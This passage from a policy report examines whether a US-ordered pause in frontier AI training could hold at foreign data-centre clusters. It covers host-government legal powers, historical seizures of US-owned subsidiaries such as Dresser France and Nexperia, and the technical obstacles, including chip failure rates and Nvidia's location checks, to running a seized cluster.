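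In September Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted under its own terms of service after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Europe. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data out and planned to use Amazon instead. A slowdown by a single company would probably work the same way at a cluster where other suppliers are available, with the company ending its own service and the customer switching to another provider.

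All these customers depended on software or servers that Microsoft ran. A US company that only rented a cluster run by Nscale or G42 would have no service to withdraw.

### What US cloud companies have promised in Europe

The dispute over the court made European governments worry about their own services. On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan, Microsoft had promised them that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means, including in court. It is adding this promise to its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to continue operations if it lost.

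Microsoft has promised only to challenge such an order in court, not to disobey it. It would have to comply if a US court upheld the order, and it might have to comply during the case unless a judge suspended the order. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data, though this had not happened.

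A training slowdown might not trigger the promise, which would matter only if a US order also stopped services that European governments use. If Microsoft only paused a training run at Sines, a ministry in Lisbon would keep its email and cloud storage.

Amazon has relied more on corporate structure. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, belongs to separate German companies whose managers are EU citizens. Amazon designed it to run without a connection to its other regions, and staff in Europe have access to a copy of the source code. If the US government ordered Amazon to shut it down, those managers would have the technical means to keep it running for a while. But Amazon owns the companies and could try to replace the managers.

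Some European clouds put a local company in charge of US software. In France, Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. France's strictest security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, limits any single non-EU shareholder to 24% of the provider and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%. The US government could order Google or Microsoft to stop sending updates to these clouds, but it could not directly order the operators to shut down.

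Richardson and colleagues suggest that US policymakers encourage American companies to keep operating roles in strategic locations, because Washington has few legal tools apart from export controls at sites that US companies don't operate. European governments want local operators for the same reason.

### European laws that forbid compliance

The EU can also make it illegal for companies to comply with US laws. Its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of US companies, to comply with the US laws listed in its annex. Those laws mainly concern Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm it.

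The EU's highest court applied the statute to a telecoms service in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The court held that the statute's ban on complying with those sanctions applied even though no US authority had ordered the company to act. If the evidence suggested that the company was complying with them, it had to prove that it had ended the contracts for another reason. But national courts also had to weigh the company's possible losses from keeping the contracts, and its parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

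The statute's annex lists no US law on AI training, so the statute would not stop a US slowdown today. The Commission can add a law, after which the European Parliament and member states have at least two months to object. The last update to the annex, in 2018, took effect two months after the Commission adopted it. An addition might therefore come in time for a year-long slowdown, but not for a six-week one.

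Even an updated statute would work poorly against a pause. A European customer could use it to challenge a cut-off, but no customer has a contract requiring Microsoft to train its next model. A lab could also say it had stopped for its own safety reasons, which would be believable after the September endorsements.

US penalties are also heavier. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the EU blocking statute is €500,000, whereas a wilful IEEPA violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. A US executive who had to break one of the two laws would therefore probably break the European one.

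The statute would cover Sines in Portugal but not Narvik, because Norway is outside the EU. Britain kept a version of the statute after leaving the EU. It also has the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures. Ministers did this in 1982 over US controls on a Soviet gas pipeline, and they could use the Act at Loughton without waiting for the EU to act.

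Two other European laws, the EU's data protection law and its Data Act, limit when a provider may hand data held in Europe to a foreign government. They could make it harder for a US operator to report to Washington what European tenants were running, but they would not keep it from stopping a job. That would hinder enforcement of a training limit more than it would hinder an outright shutdown.

### The four forms at three kinds of site

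The table covers three kinds of site. A US company runs the first kind, as CoreWeave does in southern Norway. At the second, a US company rents capacity from a foreign operator, as Microsoft does at Narvik. The third has a local operator and no US tenant. The entries are for cases where the host government does not intervene.

| Form of slowdown | US-run site | Site a US company rents | Locally run site |
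|---|---|---|---|
| One lab delays its training | Only that lab's jobs stop; the operator can serve others | The lab's jobs stop, and the chips stay idle only while it pays | No effect |
| Several labs agree | Signatories' jobs stop; the operator is free unless it signed | The same, with fewer US companies to take over the space | No effect unless the operator or tenant signs |
| Congress regulates training | Training stops if the law covers conduct abroad and, where needed, subsidiaries | The US tenant must comply; the operator can re-let to a foreign lab | No direct effect; the US could refuse new chips or bar the model from its market |
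| The president orders US companies to stop | Training probably stops within hours or days, unless a court suspends the order | The US tenant stops; the operator can re-let to a foreign lab | The operator can continue, possibly without American staff or support |

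## Legal powers and past cases of host governments taking over foreign-owned assets

A host government could change the outcome of a US slowdown by ordering an operator to keep working, putting its own manager in charge or taking the site. In France, US-owned companies have twice carried on with work that the US government had forbidden, in 1965 under a court-appointed administrator and in 1982 on the French government's orders.

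Britain, Norway and the UAE could each find a legal way to take over a foreign-owned cluster, but the required conditions and compensation would differ.

### Britain

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset. If they find a risk to national security, they can block or undo the deal, impose conditions, or appoint someone to run or supervise the business. The owner has no general right to compensation. In 2022 ministers used the Act to make Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales.

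Ministers can use the Act only when there is a deal to review. If Nscale finished its Loughton campus and kept serving the same customer, there would be no such deal. A change of tenant might count as one, because under the Act a person can gain control of an asset by gaining a right to use it or to direct its use. Ministers could therefore argue that the Act lets them review a new lease on the whole cluster. This power could help a slowdown, since US law would not stop Nscale from renting the space to a French lab.

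The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 goes much further, letting ministers make regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation" in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30, though ministers can make new ones. No government used these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic. A pause in training at US labs would hardly count as such an emergency unless it also cut off services the public depended on.

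Parliament can also pass a new law for a single case. In April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day, after the Chinese owner of British Steel prepared to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Act let ministers direct how the company used its equipment and enter the site by force if it refused, but it left ownership unchanged. This is the closest British precedent for keeping a foreign-owned site running against its owner's wishes.

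The Energy Act 1976 also lets ministers limit or ban electricity use when an emergency affects fuel or power supplies. The Communications Act 2003 lets them require the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a network provider on national-security grounds. Ministers could use either power to stop a cluster, but not to make an unwilling operator run one. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, included a broader power to issue national-security directions to data centre operators.

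### Norway

Norway's Security Act lets the government stop any planned or ongoing activity that poses a more than insignificant risk to national security. Unlike the British investment law, the Act applies even without a deal. In March 2021 the government used it to stop Rolls-Royce from selling an engine maker in Bergen to a Russian-controlled company. At Narvik, the government could probably use it to keep out a new tenant or halt a training run. The Act would be a much weaker basis for ordering an activity to continue, because the power it gives is to prevent activities.

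To order that operations continue, the government would have to use other laws. The Business Preparedness Act of 2011 applies when a crisis disrupts the supply of goods or services, and lets the authorities set priorities among customers or requisition what they need. A 1951 law allows requisition for the armed forces in war or under threat of war. The Energy Act lets the ministry ration electricity in extraordinary conditions.

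The Norwegian constitution requires full compensation when the state takes property for public use. Owners have a weaker claim to compensation when the state only restricts what they may do with their property. The government might therefore owe Nscale little for forbidding a new tenant, but a great deal for taking the chips. The general expropriation statute mainly covers land and buildings, so taking the chips permanently would probably require a new law.

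Having to pay compensation would do little to deter Norway from a takeover. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $2 trillion, and Microsoft's first contract at Narvik is worth about $1.24 billion a year.

### The UAE

Under Article 21 of the UAE's constitution, the state may take private property only for the public benefit, as the law provides, and with just compensation. The constitution leaves the definition of public benefit and the method of calculating compensation to legislation. It also allows martial law, under which the authorities could suspend constitutional protections within limits set by law.

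These rules matter most for chips that belong to Microsoft, since Sheikh Tahnoun already controls G42. The state also has influence over power and network connections as a shareholder. Abu Dhabi controls the utility TAQA, and the federal government is the largest shareholder in both national telecoms companies, e& and du.

The UAE doesn't appear to have a separate investment-screening law like Britain's. Since 2021 foreigners have been able to own most businesses outright, but listed strategic activities, including telecoms and defence, still need special approval. A data centre that served the Emirati military might need it too.

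| Country | Main trigger for a takeover | Compensation | Treaty protection for a US owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A serious emergency, or a new Act of Parliament | Emergency regulations can exclude it, but human-rights law usually requires some | European Convention on Human Rights |
| Norway | A supply crisis, war or the threat of war | Full, if the state takes the property | European Convention on Human Rights and a 1928 treaty with the United States |
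| UAE | Public benefit, as defined by law | "Just" compensation | No investment treaty with the United States |

### What a US owner could claim

The United States has investment treaties with about 40 countries, but with none of these three. Without one, a US company usually can't take the host government to international arbitration unless the government agreed to it in a contract. A company that held its chips through a British subsidiary might be able to use Britain's 1992 investment treaty with the UAE.

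In Norway and Britain, the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of foreign companies as well as citizens. It normally requires compensation reasonably related to the property's value, but this can be less than the market price. In 1986 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the compensation Britain had paid for shipbuilding and aircraft companies it nationalised in 1977, although the former owners considered it far too low. The 1928 treaty between Norway and the United States requires just compensation for US nationals' property, but does not let them start arbitration.

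US courts can also hear some claims against a foreign state that has taken property in breach of international law, for instance if a state-owned company now holds the property and does business in the United States. A state company that took over Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi could face such a claim.

None of these remedies would return a cluster soon enough to help its owner. In 1917, during the First World War, the United States itself requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian owners. An arbitration tribunal awarded Norway about $12 million in 1922, four years after the war ended. Chips lose value much faster than ships, so a similar delay would do more harm to a cluster's owner.

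### Fruehauf in 1965

Fruehauf France made truck trailers. Its American parent held two-thirds of the shares and controlled five of the eight board seats. In December 1964, Fruehauf France agreed to supply Berliet, France's largest truck maker, with equipment that Berliet planned to export to China. The US embargo on China extended to foreign companies under American control, so the US Treasury ordered the parent to stop the deal, and the parent told Fruehauf France to cancel.

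Berliet refused to release Fruehauf France from the contract and threatened to sue. Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf France's exports, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Fruehauf France faced damages of more than five million francs, and more than 600 people could have lost their jobs if it had collapsed.

The three French directors took the dispute to a commercial court, which appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris appeal court upheld the decision. The judges relied on a rule of French company law that forbids majority shareholders from abusing their power against the company's interest. In their view, the American directors had acted only to avoid punishment under US law. The court did not have to rule on the embargo.

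The Treasury then decided not to punish anyone, reasoning that the parent had not controlled the subsidiary while the administrator ran it. China received the equipment even though the embargo remained in force.

A court could do something similar to a US operator's local subsidiary, but only if someone with a right to sue asked it to. A local partner or director might, but a wholly owned subsidiary whose directors all work for the US parent may have no such person. The harm to the subsidiary would also have to be clear, as it might be if a US order made CoreWeave's Norwegian business break a contract with a large customer.

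### Dresser France in 1982

The second French case was a much more direct conflict between governments. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped US companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

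Dresser Industries of Dallas owned almost all of Dresser France through a company in Liechtenstein. The French company had agreed to build 21 compressors for the Soviet pipeline with technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976, according to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984). The French prime minister's office had already announced that France could not accept the American measures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France defies US embargo on Soviet pipeline* (1982).

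On 23 August the French government formally requisitioned Dresser France's services and ordered the company to finish and deliver the compressors. The order did not change who owned the company or the factory. Opposition politicians in France criticised the order. The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* reported that loading was delayed for a second day. French police closely supervised the loading, according to *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983). Three compressors left for the Soviet port of Riga on 26 August.

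The US Commerce Department asked for penalties two hours after the ship sailed, and the same day an official barred Dresser France from all trade in American goods and technical data. Later accounts describe the parent company cutting its subsidiary off from a computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data. If these accounts are correct, a US company was already cutting off remote access to put pressure on a foreign site in 1982.

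Dresser argued in a US court that it should not be punished for obeying the French government, especially because its employees could have faced French penalties if they had refused. The US government replied that the company had not tried to avoid the French order and had encouraged France to issue it. The court refused to suspend the American penalties.

Other European companies defied the ban. The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed French, British, Italian and German firms, and the US government penalised several of them. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige estimated that the penalties would cost four of the European companies $75 million to $600 million each in lost sales over three years. US companies would lose about $600 million.

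Those costs soon led Washington to soften its position. After 12 days it limited the penalties on Dresser France to oil and gas equipment. Perlow reports that officials worried about John Brown, a struggling British engineering company whose collapse would have embarrassed Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. On 13 November, 11 weeks after the shipment, Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced an agreement with European governments on trade with the Soviet bloc. Three hours later, France said it was not part of the agreement.

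France got the first compressors delivered but could not protect Dresser France from American penalties. The company may well have preferred that outcome to losing the contract. An AI operator with a tenant ready to pay might also welcome a host government's order to keep operating, because it could then tell Washington that it had no choice. That defence failed for Dresser, but it might be more persuasive if the host government actually threatened the operator's staff with prosecution.

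### Gazprom Germania in 2022

On 4 April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the German government took control of Gazprom Germania, the local subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, by making the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, its trustee. According to the regulator's *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)*, ownership of the subsidiary was being transferred to another company abroad without the notification that German law required. The economics ministry said the order was needed to protect public security and the gas supply (BMWK, 2022).

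The Gazprom Germania order transferred the shareholders' voting rights to the regulator. Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* quotes the order's terms, which let the regulator dismiss and appoint managers, give them instructions, and approve or refuse any sale of assets. The company's staff could keep running the business under the regulator's control.

The original order was due to expire in September, but in May the German parliament passed a law giving the government stronger powers to place operators of critical infrastructure under trusteeship or expropriate them (Oppenhoff, 2022). The government moved the trusteeship onto that legal basis in June and took full ownership in November, seven months after the original order.

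Russia responded in May by sanctioning the company and cutting off its gas. The trustee had to buy replacement supplies, and the company needed public money. Global Trade Alert records German loans of up to €9.8 billion in June, rising to €13.8 billion in November. In April 2023 Russia took over the management of the Russian businesses of the European energy companies Uniper and Fortum.

Germany could replace the gas because other countries also sold gas. But a government that took over an AI cluster could not easily replace its supply of advanced chips, because companies that use American technology make nearly all of them.

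### Nexperia in 2025

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, for the first time. The minister was worried that Nexperia's chief executive was moving production capacity, money and technology to a foreign company, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025).

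The Dutch order under the Goods Availability Act barred Nexperia for one year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff. The Minister of Economic Affairs could also block or reverse company decisions, while normal production continued (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act gives little detail on when the minister may use such powers, which seems to leave the minister a lot of discretion.

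At about the same time, members of Nexperia's management went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for disputes within companies. The court suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. It stressed that the Chinese parent still owned the shares and had only temporarily lost its majority of votes, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. As in the Fruehauf case, a court was able to act against the owner because people inside the company asked it to.

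The Dutch authorities had control of Nexperia's headquarters but not of its production. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and carmakers feared a shortage. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after it was issued. Deliveries had partly resumed by December.

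The court's measures stayed in place, and the company split in two. Its Chinese arm found other suppliers for the silicon wafers it had been getting from Europe, and the Dutch side added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). By November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

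On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to drop some of its claims in China. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million but argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are now looking for outside investors. They say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake, but Wingtech accuses them of planning an expropriation.

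Washington's role was the reverse of its role in the French cases. Nexperia was about to come under American trade restrictions because of its Chinese owner, and it had promised the Dutch government that it would change how it was run. The court gave Nexperia's failure to make those changes as one reason for intervening. A host government may therefore take control of a foreign-owned company partly to satisfy the United States. If Washington wanted Nscale to leave chips idle, the Norwegian government could enforce that under its own laws.

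### How well the cases apply to AI clusters

The French cases show that an ally may defy Washington when it has jobs and contracts to protect. They are weaker evidence that an ally could run an AI cluster after taking it over. Dresser France had its own factory and workforce, and the French government needed the company to finish and ship goods it already knew how to make. A host government that wanted to train a new AI model would need to keep the cluster running for months, probably without the American company's cooperation. Whether it could is mainly a technical question.

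The location of the staff matters too. Dresser's employees were in France, where the government could punish them, but the people with administrative access at Narvik could be abroad.

In both French cases, the local company also had a business reason to do what the authorities wanted. The cases are therefore a better guide to how a landlord or neocloud that is losing rent would act than to how a lab that has chosen to slow down would. Nscale would probably need very little pressure from the Norwegian government to take on a new tenant, but OpenAI's staff would have no similar reason to help the UAE continue a training run that their company had stopped.

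These cases are also famous because a government or court intervened, so we can't tell from them how often governments in the same position do nothing. When Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026, no host government seems to have taken over a data centre in response, but the controls lasted only 18 days and customers could use other models.

All four cases are European. The best-known Emirati precedent is in oil, where Abu Dhabi took 25% of its main concessions in 1973 and raised its share to 60% the following year. It left Western companies with the other 40%, whereas several of its neighbours took over their oil industries completely. Abu Dhabi still wanted the companies' expertise and investment, and it has similar reasons to keep Microsoft and OpenAI.

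### Steps short of seizure

A government can get much of what it wants from a cluster without taking it over. The steps below are listed from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Closest precedent | What it could mean at a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve some capacity for local users | Nscale and Aker's promise of priority access at Narvik | The operator gives part of the cluster to universities, companies or ministries |
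| Forbid changes without permission | Nexperia, 2025 | The operator may not remove chips or end local contracts |
| Order the company to do a job | Dresser France, 1982 | The operator has to keep serving a named customer |
| Replace the managers | Fruehauf, 1965, and Gazprom Germania, 2022 | A trustee gives instructions to the local company's staff |
| Take ownership | Gazprom Germania, late 2022 | The state owns the company or its chips |

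Reserving capacity for local users would usually pose little risk to a training slowdown, but it could matter much more at a very large site. If Norway reserved 10% of the capacity that Epoch AI forecasts at Narvik for the end of 2026, local users would get about 26,500 H100-equivalents. A training run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 years on those chips. But 10% of a fully built Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would be about 202,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the same run in 22 months.

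A ban on changes might be more important than it looks, because it would let the host government stop Microsoft from shipping its chips out of the country without having to run anything itself. If relations got worse, the government could still take the chips. The ban could also conflict directly with a US order to delete model weights or shut out a local customer, since either might count as a forbidden change.

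Governments can also set conditions before a cluster is built. A developer that needs land and a grid connection may agree to local access in return. An American company would find such a condition much harder to challenge than a seizure, because it would have agreed to the condition in advance.

### What might deter a host government

The most direct threat is the loss of future chips and support. This would seriously hurt the UAE because it has hardly begun to fill its planned campus.

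Cutting off supplies also hurts the country that does it. In 1982 Baldrige expected American companies to lose about as much as the worst-hit European company. In the Nexperia case, China and the Netherlands both eased their measures within two months. Nvidia and the US cloud companies would probably ask the US government to settle a dispute over a cluster quickly, especially if the host country was a large customer.

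Governments would also worry about losing future investment. Microsoft and other US companies would be much less willing to build in a country that had just seized a data centre, and companies in other industries might be too. This should be a strong deterrent for the UAE, which has spent decades attracting foreign business. The UAE also has a lot of money in the United States, which an American president could freeze, and in March 2025 it promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years. Norway is exposed in the same way, since about half of its sovereign wealth fund is in American investments.

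The strongest deterrent to seizure in the Gulf may be dependence on US military protection. The UAE has been under Iranian attack this year and relies on American air-defence systems and interceptors, so seizing an American company's cluster during the war would be a serious risk. Western European governments also depended on US protection when they defied Reagan in 1982, but they were not under attack at the time.

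The United States would also struggle to carry out a threat to withdraw that protection. It has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base and needs Emirati support against Iran. Leaving the UAE exposed over a dispute about chips would put US forces at risk and alarm other US partners in the region.

These threats are much more believable as a response to a seizure than to a milder step. Washington would be very unlikely to withhold interceptors because the UAE had reserved a tenth of a cluster for its own universities. The UAE could start with a small share and raise it later, without ever taking a step as drastic as sending police to the site.

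## Technical evidence on running a cluster without its US operator

A government that used police to seize a cluster would gain the building and the working chips inside. How soon it could use them would depend mostly on whether a local operator or a US company had been running the site.

### What a new operator would need

Nobody can start a job without administrative access to the servers and the network. If the US company refused to hand over that access, the host government would have to rebuild the cluster's software. Rebuilding it could take weeks or months, depending on how the company had secured the machines, and might fail on some of them.

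US cloud companies also tend to run part of their management software from outside the host country. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud specially to work without Amazon's other cloud regions, so an ordinary Amazon or Microsoft site probably would not keep running for long if its parent company cut it off. A Google site could be even harder to keep running because Google mostly uses its own chips, called TPUs, and far fewer outside engineers know how to run those than Nvidia's.

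Installed drivers and firmware (the basic software inside a device) keep working when updates stop, but the cluster gradually becomes less reliable and less secure. Training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, urgent security patches and driver updates, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions in AI training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a firmware bug at Meta that made storage drives stop accepting new data. An operator cut off from the manufacturer would have to put up with a bug like that or find other drives.

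Network engineers would be hard to replace. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-chip cluster lasted five years on average, the first failure would come within half an hour. Some faults only slow the cluster down, which makes them harder to find. Meta has built software that checks every chip for signs of trouble every 5–20 seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. A new operator would have to do without such tools or build its own.

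Power and cooling should be easier to maintain, because the engineers who run them usually live nearby and many work for the landlord. Khazna's staff, for example, could probably keep the buildings in Abu Dhabi running if every American left.

Training also needs code and data, which normally belong to the tenant. Even a local operator such as Nscale would not have them, though it could rent the cluster to a lab that did. For smaller models, much of what a new team needs is public. The *LLM360 K2* project trained a 65-billion-parameter model and published its code, data and intermediate versions. Nobody has published the equivalent for a frontier model.

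| What the cluster needs | Local operator | Government that takes over a US-run site |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative access | Has it | Needs the US company's help or has to rebuild the software |
| Software and firmware updates | Keeps the installed versions | Keeps some, but may lose the US company's own software |
| Spare parts | Has some stock and its own suppliers | Has whatever the US company left |
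| Network engineers | Has them | Has to hire them |
| Power and cooling engineers | Has them | Can probably keep the landlord's |
| Training code and data | Needs a tenant that has them | Has to find a lab or use public ones |
| Model weights | Needs a tenant's, or a model that anyone may download | The same, unless the US lab left a readable copy |

### How often large training runs fail

Most training software needs every chip to work in step. When one chip or cable fails, the whole job usually stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

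*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused or probably caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because Meta's software handled most restarts automatically.

In newer figures from Salpekar and colleagues, a repeated training job on about 32,000 chips at Meta had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight chips, as is usual for H100s, the whole job had about nine interruptions a day.

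Dividing the total running time of all the chips by the number of interruptions makes runs of different sizes comparable:

| Training run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 14 hours | 13,900 |
| A typical 1,024-chip job at Meta | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| Meta's newer job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,500 |

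The OPT-175B figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the figure for the 1,024-chip job comes from *TrainMover*. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, but this is so close to the Llama 3 rate that it probably comes from the same run.

Meta's chips ran about six times as long between interruptions in the newer job as in OPT-175B. Much of that improvement came from Meta's staff learning to isolate bad chips early and fix recurring faults. A government that took over a cluster with a new team could expect a failure rate nearer the top of the table. That rate would not rule out training. Meta finished OPT-175B even though failures took up 56% of the training time, according to an estimate cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

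Larger clusters lose more training time to failures. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes and a restart that takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful training. Meta raised this to 80% with new software that lets most of the cluster continue while one part recovers. A new operator without that software would lose much of a very large site's capacity to failures and restarts.

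### How many of 30,000 chips would survive

People sometimes use the Llama 3 run to estimate that about 9% of chips fail each year. Data Center Dynamics reports that faulty chips caused 148 of the run's 419 interruptions and that the memory attached to the chips caused 72. That is 220 faults among 16,384 chips in 54 days, or 1.34%, which is equivalent to 9.1% a year. The count of 148 may be too high, since the article also gives it as 30.1% of the interruptions, which would be 126 and would lower the annual rate to 8.2%.

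Suppose a cluster has 30,000 chips, about as many as Microsoft's second Narvik contract covers, and nobody can replace the ones that fail. At 9% a year:

- After one year, 30,000 × 0.91 = 27,300 chips would remain.
- After three years, 30,000 × 0.91³ = about 22,600 would remain.

The cluster would lose about a quarter of its chips in three years. The true loss is probably smaller, mainly because the 9% counts interruptions rather than dead chips. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed jobs quickly, separates faults that need a repair from those that a restart on the same hardware can fix. A restart fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. If the same shares applied to chip faults, the 9% would fall to between 2% and 7%.

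One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. In Meta's newer job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through corrupted calculations. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a European model trained on a newly installed machine, notes that new clusters have more faulty chips. The interruption rate in the first months may therefore overstate the rate in later years.

Meta's newer data support a lower failure rate. Chip and memory faults caused about 30% of the interruptions, which implies that roughly 3% of chips fail each year. Including faults in the connections between chips and the rest of the server raises the rate to about 5%.

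| Chips that fail each year | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29,100 | 27,400 |
| 5% | 28,500 | 25,700 |
| 9% | 27,300 | 22,600 |

Some evidence suggests higher failure rates. Meta's figure of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips implies almost three times as many failures per chip as in the 32,000-chip job, so the rate in very large clusters may be back near 9%. *Leto* also cites a study in which H100s had serious memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. Nvidia's Rubin chips are too new to have a long public record, and they could be more or less reliable.

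If 9% of chips failed at random each year, only 47% of eight-chip servers would have all eight working after a year (0.91⁸). A server with seven good chips can still do useful work, and technicians could combine parts from damaged servers, but an inexperienced team would leave some good chips idle.

The highest failure rates come from IBM, where *ReviveMoE* cites hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which needed a repair by the vendor. The figure may well count servers, not chips. At these rates, if no failed hardware returned to service, a 30,000-chip cluster would have 16,200–23,500 working chips after one year and 4,700–14,500 after three. This is a pessimistic case, because most operators can fix at least some faults themselves.

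A new operator would also need to stock parts other than chips. At the rate Alibaba reported for its own data centres, about 17 of 30,000 network links would fail each month. Cables and optical parts have several suppliers, so a host government could probably replace those without Nvidia. It could also keep the cluster running longer by storing spare chips. At a 5% failure rate, 1,500 spares would cover the first year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which draws on two and a half years of error records from one US system, estimates that large clusters need 5–20% spare capacity in any case.

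### Chip location checks

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. The requirement should apply to Nscale, and probably to G42, which calls itself a neocloud. It does not apply to CoreWeave or Microsoft, because they are American.

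Nvidia has not announced a start date for its location verification tool or a penalty for refusing it, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites an assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that timing a signal between a chip and a trusted server can locate the chip to within about 20 miles at best. Such checks could show that a chip had moved from Narvik to China, but not whether it was in Loughton or Waltham Cross.

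Checking the chips' location also wouldn't help in most disputes over a slowdown. If the Norwegian government seized a cluster, or Nscale let a French lab use it, the chips would stay where they were and pass every location check.

The usage data could be more helpful. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, network traffic and how busy each chip is, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Heim and colleagues judged that this kind of data would probably let a cloud provider tell training from inference, so Nvidia might be able to detect the start of a large training run at a foreign neocloud. But Nvidia designed the service for the chips' operators, and it is unclear whether BIS would get more data than it needs for location audits. If a seized cluster stopped sending reports, Nvidia would know that something had changed but not what the chips were doing.

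The US government has used simpler trackers too. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some chip shipments to catch diversion to China. Hussain proposed making trackers a formal part of the rules for the UAE, but the export rule BIS issued for the country in July did not do so.

### Remote shut-off

Nvidia denies that anyone can turn off its chips remotely. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chips had such a feature (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips do not have kill switches and should not, because hackers or hostile governments could use them too. The company compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to give officials access to encrypted phone calls, in which researchers found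 design flaws.

The main public evidence that Nvidia's chips have no shut-off is the company's own statement. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since few foreign buyers would want a chip that Washington could disable, but the same reason makes it unlikely that Nvidia would secretly build such a chip. Fleet Intelligence does not add a shut-off either. Nvidia describes it as read-only software that cannot change how a chip works.

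CoreWeave could still turn off its machines in Norway from the United States, because it controls the servers. But once a host government replaced CoreWeave's access with its own, neither CoreWeave nor Nvidia could stop the chips from running. A US operator that wanted to keep a cluster idle would have to act before it lost control.

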